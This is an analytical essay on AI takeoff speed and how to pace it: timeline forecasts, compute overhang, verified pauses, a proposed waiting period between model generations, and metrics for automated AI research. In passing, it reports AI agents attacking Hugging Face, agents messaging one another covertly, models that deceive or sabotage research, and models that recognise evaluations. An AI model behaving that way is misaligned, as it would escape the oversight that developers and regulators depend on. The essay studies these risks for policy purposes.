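The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo later pushed his timeline back, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that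 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again within three months because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

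A model that gave such low odds to something so close is a poor basis for a timetable. The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which outsiders can't check. Scher and colleagues argue instead that governments should set conservative limits because nobody can say when dangerous abilities will appear. Their limit on training computation would apply in any year, but someone still has to decide when the danger justifies imposing it, and that decision requires some forecasting.

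The latest revision creates a timing problem for Plan A. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for verifying a deal would take one to two years to prepare, and in the scenario the two countries reach agreement in 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it could come before the equipment or the agreement is ready. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first and the international agreement afterwards. The simplest domestic version, in which auditors check that companies use all their computing power to serve customers, would need little preparation.

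## Is the speed of takeoff a fact to predict or a choice to make?

The speed of takeoff depends partly on how much companies spend, what they publish and how soon they use a new model to develop its successor. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Many other forecasts leave out that condition, as if the speed were already fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people can change the size of the risk by how they build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

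### What people can and can't change

In the equation for software progress, how much extra researchers help (λ) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) are facts about research that nobody chooses. The distance to the physical limits of software is also a fact. But people do choose the research input. A company can put all its AI systems to work on AI research or rent most of them to customers.

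Suppose a company has AI do all its research on a fixed stock of chips, with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. The returns to research, r, are then 1.2, so progress accelerates. If the company uses only a tenth of its AI systems for research, progress is about a quarter as fast (0.1^0.6 ≈ 0.25). But r is the same, so progress still accelerates, and its pace doubles over ten doublings of efficiency. To keep the pace steady, the company would have to reduce the share of its systems doing research by about 11% at each doubling. After ten doublings, it would be using a little under a third of the original share. An r above 1 therefore means that progress will accelerate if people let research input grow with the software, which they can choose not to do.

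Large data centres take about two years to build, so nobody can do much about next year's supply of computing power. The supply two or three years from now is still a choice, because it depends on what companies order today.

Companies also choose what to share. Publishing a better training method helps competitors catch up and can speed up the whole field, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast a company is moving. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example of this trade-off.

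Competition makes these choices feel less free. Amodei admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". But he thinks a leader has more power to improve other companies' safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their practices. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

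A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by little more than the length of its lead, because its closest competitor soon overtakes it. If all the leading companies slowed down together, they could delay it for much longer. Each company can therefore treat the pace as a fact to predict, even though the companies are jointly choosing it.

### OpenAI's case for an early start

In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. It argued in a footnote that takeoff was more likely to be slow if AGI came soon, because developers could probably coordinate more easily in the near future and the first AGI would have less of a computing overhang to exploit.

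By itself, this doesn't show that AGI should come soon. AGI that arrived late and then developed slowly would be safer still, since people would have more time both before and during takeoff. The argument is that the world may not get both a late arrival and a slow takeoff, and that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, legislators can respond to problems they have seen, and the public can practise living with powerful AI.

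Amodei made a similar judgement about the value of time in September 2026. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

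OpenAI was probably right that coordination would get harder. In early 2023 only a few companies were near the frontier, and all of them were Western. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei now thinks the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. Any agreement to slow down therefore has to include more companies, and will probably soon have to include a rival government.

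OpenAI did not expect an early start to be enough. It wrote that the final stages of the transition would probably be quick even if it began slowly, and that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures". It also suggested that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit how fast their training computation grew. The early start was supposed to make such agreements easier, so the argument for starting early is much weaker if nobody makes them.

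### Would a pause store up a jump?

People often use overhang as an argument against pausing. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, the first company to resume can use all the chips that have accumulated.

Suppose large training runs stop for two years while the computing power available for the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as quarterly sales of AI chips have been growing. The first run after the pause could then be 6.25 times as large as the last one before it. Training runs have normally grown fivefold a year, so this would be nearly 14 months of growth in one step. The pause would still delay the frontier by about ten months, but researchers would lose the chance to study the models that would have come in between.

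The jump would be larger if researchers also kept improving their methods with small experiments. If efficiency tripled each year, two years of research would multiply the jump by nine, and the first new run would be equivalent to one 56 times as large as the last one before the pause. A pause that limits only the size of training runs is therefore particularly likely to be followed by a jump.

A better-designed pause could avoid much of this. Plan A would control the supply of new chips, and MIRI's agreement would ban the research that makes models more efficient. Governments could also require developers to increase the size of their training runs gradually after a pause. An overhang makes a large jump possible, but somebody still has to decide to make it, and companies are most likely to do so if they are racing.

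Racing also adds to the stock of chips. Chip sales are growing quickly because AI companies are ordering more, partly with money that investors offered after products like ChatGPT succeeded. A developer that hurries to use up the existing overhang may therefore pay for a larger one. If chipmakers expected a long pause, they would probably build fewer factories, and the overhang would be smaller than calculated.

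The overhang argument is a good reason to include chips and research in a pause, but a poor reason to hurry. A company that hurries will almost certainly make AGI arrive sooner, but it may not make progress after that any slower.

### Does OpenAI's growth fit its argument?

OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. This fits the 2023 argument in one respect. If a company uses new chips as soon as they arrive, it builds up no unused stock, and its models can improve in fairly small steps.

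However, the argument was about using chips before too many accumulated, and OpenAI's orders increase the number that companies will have when AI can take over the research. Three years of threefold growth would give OpenAI 27 times as much computing power, or more if chips got cheaper, so it could run at least 27 times as many AI researchers. The median guess in Forethought's model is that each doubling of the research workforce raises the pace of software progress by 0.3 of a doubling. At that rate, 27 times as many researchers would make progress about 2.7 times as fast from the start, not counting the extra experiments the chips could run.

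The growth since 2023 has therefore probably made the slow takeoff that OpenAI wanted harder to achieve. OpenAI could reply that competitors would have bought the chips if it hadn't, and Anthropic's computing spending has been growing even faster. This may be true, but it is an argument about competition and has little to do with overhang. OpenAI's own answer to competition in *Planning for AGI and beyond* was an agreement to limit the growth of computing power, and no such agreement exists.

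OpenAI is still raising money to expand. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might relieve some of the pressure to move fast, but the new private investors will presumably expect a return too.

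### From verified pauses to a voluntary accord

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to join such a pause if the other leading developers did.

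The hard part of a pause is checking that everyone has stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that, unlike silos, also have ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead from those that stopped. Anthropic noted that governments had built ways to verify arms treaties, but that this took decades. Anthropic could pause on its own immediately, but it thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

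The following month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help create this option. Stan (2026) reported their letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control its results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

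The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for people with different views on takeoff to sign. Even someone who expected slow progress could agree that mechanisms for slowing down should exist before anyone needed them. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

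In September, Amodei went further and wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, because of AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some coordination might be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's actions. Model training would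 continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard their models.

According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, expressed support within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, disagreed.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump had told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

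- Internal controls would monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
- A separate internal team would check that those controls worked.
- An outside auditor or evaluator would check them too.
- An independent committee of the board would oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

These controls could make development safer, and a company might move more slowly if an auditor found serious problems. But none of the four layers limits the pace of progress or sets a point at which a company must stop. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

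### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

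Amodei also announced that Anthropic would adopt a much shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after finishing training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research into greater capabilities, though the company can still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would continue beyond January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

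The simplest way to estimate the total delay from a waiting period is to multiply its length by the number of model generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations separate today's models from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. A 14-day wait per generation would then add up to 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months.

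These totals are correct only if research stops completely during each wait. But the company can continue to use its previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays research by W × (1 − 1/s) days. For example, if the new model would double the speed of research, the company does half as much during the wait as it would with the new model, so a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. The table gives the total delay over six generations.

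| Wait for each model | Research stops during the wait | New model would double the speed of research | New model would speed up research by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model. Lifland reports that making every improved model wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median results from very uncertain forecasts. The delays are much shorter than the totals for six full waits, partly because the project expects full automation of AI research so soon that few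 waits would come before it.

In the same model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Research continues in the meantime, so the company will know more when it starts the run. The six weeks may be more valuable for the security work than for delaying those capabilities.

A waiting period matters most if takeoff is very fast, because it sets a minimum time between training one generation of AI and using it to help build the next. At most about four generations a year could help build their successors with a 90-day wait, compared with up to 26 with a 14-day wait. If a generation normally took four months, a 14-day wait would add only about 12% to that time, but if AI had cut the time to two weeks, the wait would double it.

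The length of the wait also determines whether people can learn much from it. OpenAI took 68 days to respond effectively after its agents first left messages for one another, which is within the range Amodei wants in law but nearly five times as long as Anthropic's own two-week wait. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious fault and go back to an older model, but would rarely be enough to find the cause, fix it and test the fix.

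Companies could also weaken the rule without breaking it. A law that applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" might miss a series of small improvements. If it applied to every new model, a company might train fewer, larger ones, and the jumps between them would be harder to learn from. Ideas and experiments could also accumulate until the new model was available to use them, creating a small overhang. Evaluators would have to separate capability research from safety research, which can be hard.

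### Who should set the pace?

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. In September, Amodei acknowledged that when Anthropic asked for regulation, critics accused it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit.

The suspicion has some basis. Delaying every frontier company by the same number of days would tend to keep them in the same order, which suits a company near the front. Anthropic also already does some of what the law would require, so its competitors would have more to change. But the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to capture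 its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either. The accord that Sacks praised gives the companies more control over the rules than the plan would, because it lets them police themselves.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but wants stronger regulation. Writing about the September essay, he grants that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering, which took place in November. He also objects to the comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks accept supervisors only when the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines.

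Amodei's November proposal partly answers this criticism because it would let government agencies block a model. Anthropic has also accepted some commercial cost by delaying pretraining and pausing general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier promise to pause, so Karpf has good reason to give its promises little weight until a law makes them binding.

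### Is a slowdown enough?

Häggström objects that Anthropic is barely slowing down. He compares the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he revised the figure to 85. He wants the driver to stop. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do.

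Häggström is right that 84 days is very little, and even that figure is generous because it assumes that no research happens during the waits. But a complete stop by Anthropic alone might not delay the frontier by much more. If the next company is three months behind, it will reach the same point about three months later. A longer delay would require other companies to stop or governments to act. Supporters of a unilateral stop expect it to bring this about by raising awareness, and a leading company that gave up its business over the danger would certainly attract attention, but nobody has good evidence about how competitors or governments would respond. His moral argument doesn't depend on their response, since a company can be wrong to build something dangerous even if someone else would build it.

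The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's proposed law, including the waiting period, which it thinks should be longer. It prefers its own computing caps to his idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Its deeper disagreement with him is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping in the research.

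If many years are necessary, American law alone cannot provide them, because the United States is at most about a year ahead of China. If research stopped during every proposed wait, even six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months and use up the whole lead. If the old models continued the research during the waits at half the rate of the new ones, the delay would be about six to nine months, and the United States would stay ahead only if its lead was close to a year.

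Amodei replies that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls to preserve the lead. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither he nor Lifland has a measurement of how much safer an extra month makes the next model, so their estimates of the time needed rest largely on judgement. But Lifland's position matters in practice even to someone who is unsure, because an agreement with China would take time to negotiate and verify, and governments would have to start before they knew whether they needed it. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this, but a hotline gives neither country a way to check whether the other has slowed down.

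## What happens to each plan if its speed assumption is wrong?

Governments and companies have to choose a plan before they know how fast AI will progress, and they could guess wrong. The table shows how three types of plan would probably fare under three kinds of progress.

| Plan | Gradual progress | Smooth in inputs, very fast by the calendar | A true jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and correct | Developers fix most of the faults they notice before the next large gain | Models outgrow each fix before it is ready | The first warning may be the catastrophe itself |
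| Slow down at a threshold | People get ample warning but lose some time to false alarms | The plan works if developers test often and stop within days or weeks | A model may pass the threshold and do harm before anyone tests it |
| Halt in advance | People lose years of benefits and of learning from use | People gain time for as long as the halt holds | The halt prevents the jump if it also covers research and unused chips |

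### Late warnings and weakening halts

A developer that releases AI systems and corrects problems as they appear would have trouble noticing that progress was no longer gradual. Its earlier fixes would have worked, so it would have good reason to trust its method. If AI then took over the research, the developer might discover that progress had sped up only when a fix arrived far too late.

A threshold should help in this situation, but only if someone checks often enough whether it has been crossed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The results depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, AI advances through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the total risk. The monthly risk passes Gan's ceiling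 of about 5% for the whole industry just after month 13.

A regulator who tested every six months would find nothing wrong at month 12 and would next test at month 18, when takeoff was over. Testing every three months would reveal the problem at month 15, but the regulator would then have less than a month to act. In Gan's model, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops reducing the risk just before month 16, because by then the existing AI model is so dangerous that running it during the pause adds more risk than the research removes.

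A halt in advance avoids this problem, but it gets harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. At the start, the developer in second place would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of full compliance, it would need less than six, so inspectors would have less than half as long to discover cheating and respond. These figures hardly change if a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18, so even someone who expects a slower takeoff can't assume that a halt would be easier to enforce.

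### When does a halt pay?

Suppose a halt does harm C, a catastrophe does harm L, and an intelligence explosion has probability p. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an explosion always ends in catastrophe unless the halt prevents it, which it does with probability q. The expected benefit of the halt is then p × q × L. Halting is worthwhile if this is more than C, so p has to exceed C/(qL).

The table gives invented figures for two people who disagree about AI, with L set at 100.

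| | Cost of a halt (C) | Chance that it works (q) | Halting pays if p exceeds | Own estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an explosion | 2 | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Expects a normal technology | 10 | 10% | 100% | 5% |

If they swapped their estimates of p, the first person would still want a halt at 5%, and the second would still oppose one at 50%. But if the second person came to believe a halt had a 50% chance of working, their threshold would fall to 20%, and evidence about takeoff speed could then persuade them to support one.

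Estimates of q depend on how the pause is used. Gan assumes that a year-long pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual level, would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the company moved its research computing to safety, the risk would fall to 15%. In the version that is easiest to check, all the computing power would go to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest rule for American companies. By the same formula, the risk would then fall only to about 57%. For a pause of the same length, q therefore ranges from about a quarter to four-fifths.

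All these figures depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could both keep the risk below the ceiling and limit the delay to a year. Estimates of the danger also vary. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

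People disagree at least as much about C. Gan measures it as the cost to customers, and finds that the cheapest policy of one type that stays within both limits would cost them about 4% of the value of five years of AI services. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures it in lives. Considering only people alive now, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

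In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 or so that an average person has left. The model leaves out many important considerations, and Bostrom doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk.

Even on this view, a short pause can lose relatively few lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year halt loses those lives. If the halt has a 50% chance of working (q), its expected benefit exceeds this loss when the chance that everyone dies without it (p) is above 1.5%. A 40-year halt would lose the equivalent of about 30% of the population, so p would have to exceed 30% even if the halt was certain to work. This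 fits Bostrom's conclusion that the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Other models justify much less risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a case with a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and a possible extinction 50 years later because people can't correct the AI. In that case, building the AI is worthwhile only if the chance that people can't correct it is below 1.2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. These models differ mainly in the values they assume, so better forecasts of takeoff speed would not make their conclusions agree.

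### Safety work for more than one world

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed also affects which safety research is worth doing. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so the people who already fear a catastrophe do most of the alignment work and have to solve the technical problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults as stronger ones, and companies assign many engineers to fix them. Researchers who fear a catastrophe should then look for problems that companies would neglect.

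Shlegeris's own example was using current AI to help people evaluate the next system. He once saw such methods as a special contribution by safety researchers, but came to think companies would obviously try simple versions of them anyway.

One reader replied that training would hide the faults, and Wentworth shares this worry. Shlegeris expected that users would notice some faults anyway and that small disasters would persuade more people. Events have mostly matched his expectations. Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, and the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face.

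Another reader raises an objection that is harder to answer: gradual progress won't save anyone if the necessary safety research takes a year longer than takeoff, however long takeoff lasts. Some research takes years no matter how many people work on it, so it has to start early whether takeoff is fast or slow.

Google DeepMind calls its answer to this uncertainty an "anytime" approach. The company thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 but is very unsure, so it concentrates on safeguards it could quickly add to the way it already trains models. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, some other methods might provide stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

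Safeguards of this kind help whether progress is gradual or fast, though a company that can add one quickly may still need months to learn whether it works. They protect much less against a sudden jump in capability. DeepMind concedes that if AI went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

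### Rules that change with the evidence

A government or company could also prepare strict measures and use them only when an indicator moves. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, advises companies to watch for signs that AI is speeding up AI progress, and to have outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time those signs appear.

Such a rule can help people who disagree about halting to agree. Suppose the chance of an explosion in the next year is 10%, and an indicator gives warning of 80% of explosions but also raises a false alarm in 10% of years without one. After an alarm, the chance rises to 47%. If there is no alarm, it falls to about 2%. Someone who would halt above 4% and someone who would halt above 20% disagree at 10%, but both would halt after an alarm and neither would halt without one. The rule doesn't help the person in the earlier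 table whose threshold is 100%. Waiting also has a drawback, because a later halt may have a lower q, as it does in Gan's main scenario.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for flexible rules. In the model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they can't reverse, and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Under their assumptions, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

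However, the company in the model scales up exactly as far as it chooses. After a true jump, the company would have gone further than it chose, and the next revision of the cap could come too late.

Real indicators are also hard to interpret. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives estimates for Claude Mythos Preview both above and below a doubling in the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026, an alarm set to go off at a doubling would therefore have depended on which estimate was used. If it had gone off, it would have looked false once Claude Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend, then early by November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

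Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures before an intelligence explosion, because it would outpace normal policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

People have to agree on what should trigger such a rule before anyone can use it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025. The researchers disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

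### Fourteen measurements of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could use. They cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper describes tests of research ability as leading indicators and many of the other metrics as lagging. The table extends this distinction to all 14.

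| | What it measures | When it would give warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's scores on tests of AI research | Before automation | Tests leave out long, vague projects, and models soon reach the top score |
| 2 | Scores of people, AI, and the two together | Before automation | Results depend on which people and tasks the testers choose |
| 3 | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Before wider use | An AI that chose to sabotage research might act differently |
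| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Before wider use | Models may recognise the tests |
| 5 | The fall in computing power needed for a given score | As progress accelerates | Larger training runs can cause the same fall |
| 6 | Staff reports of AI use and productivity | During automation | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | During automation | Staff may understate it |
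| 8 | How researchers spend their time | During automation | A change in company priorities can look like automation |
| 9 | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | After the work | Reviewers may miss errors that only AI makes |
| 10 | AI's attempts to subvert real research | After an attempt | Nobody counts the attempts that stay hidden |
| 11 | The number of researchers and their performance | Late in automation | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do everything |
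| 12 | How a company divides its computing power | Early in automation | Customer demand also changes the division |
| 13 | Computing's share of research spending | During automation | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| 14 | What AI may do without human approval | Possibly before automation | Staff may approve requests without checking them |

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

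Even an accurate survey would be hard to interpret, because estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must be for overall progress to double. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. METR (2026) includes a guess that progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five times and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies around eight. Anthropic thought a doubling would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly 40 times. These estimates don't all define productivity in the same way, but taken at face value, they mean that an answer of "four times" could indicate that progress had already doubled or that it was nowhere near doubling.

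Counting output is no more reliable. METR suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would to do the same job, and that researchers may produce some code just because they enjoy working with AI.

Chan and colleagues warn that one remaining bottleneck could hide a sudden acceleration. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 20 times as fast. At 99%, it would be 100 times as fast. A metric that tracked the share of work done by AI would rise by only four percentage points while the pace of research rose fivefold.

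Several metrics together would be harder to misread than one. For example, it would be worrying if AI took a larger part in major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Computing budgets and permission lists may be particularly useful for early warning, because a company has to give AI systems chips and authority before they can do much research by themselves. But both are commercially sensitive, so companies may share them only with governments or auditors. To avoid government intervention, companies could also understate how much they had automated, especially if the figures could trigger a pause.
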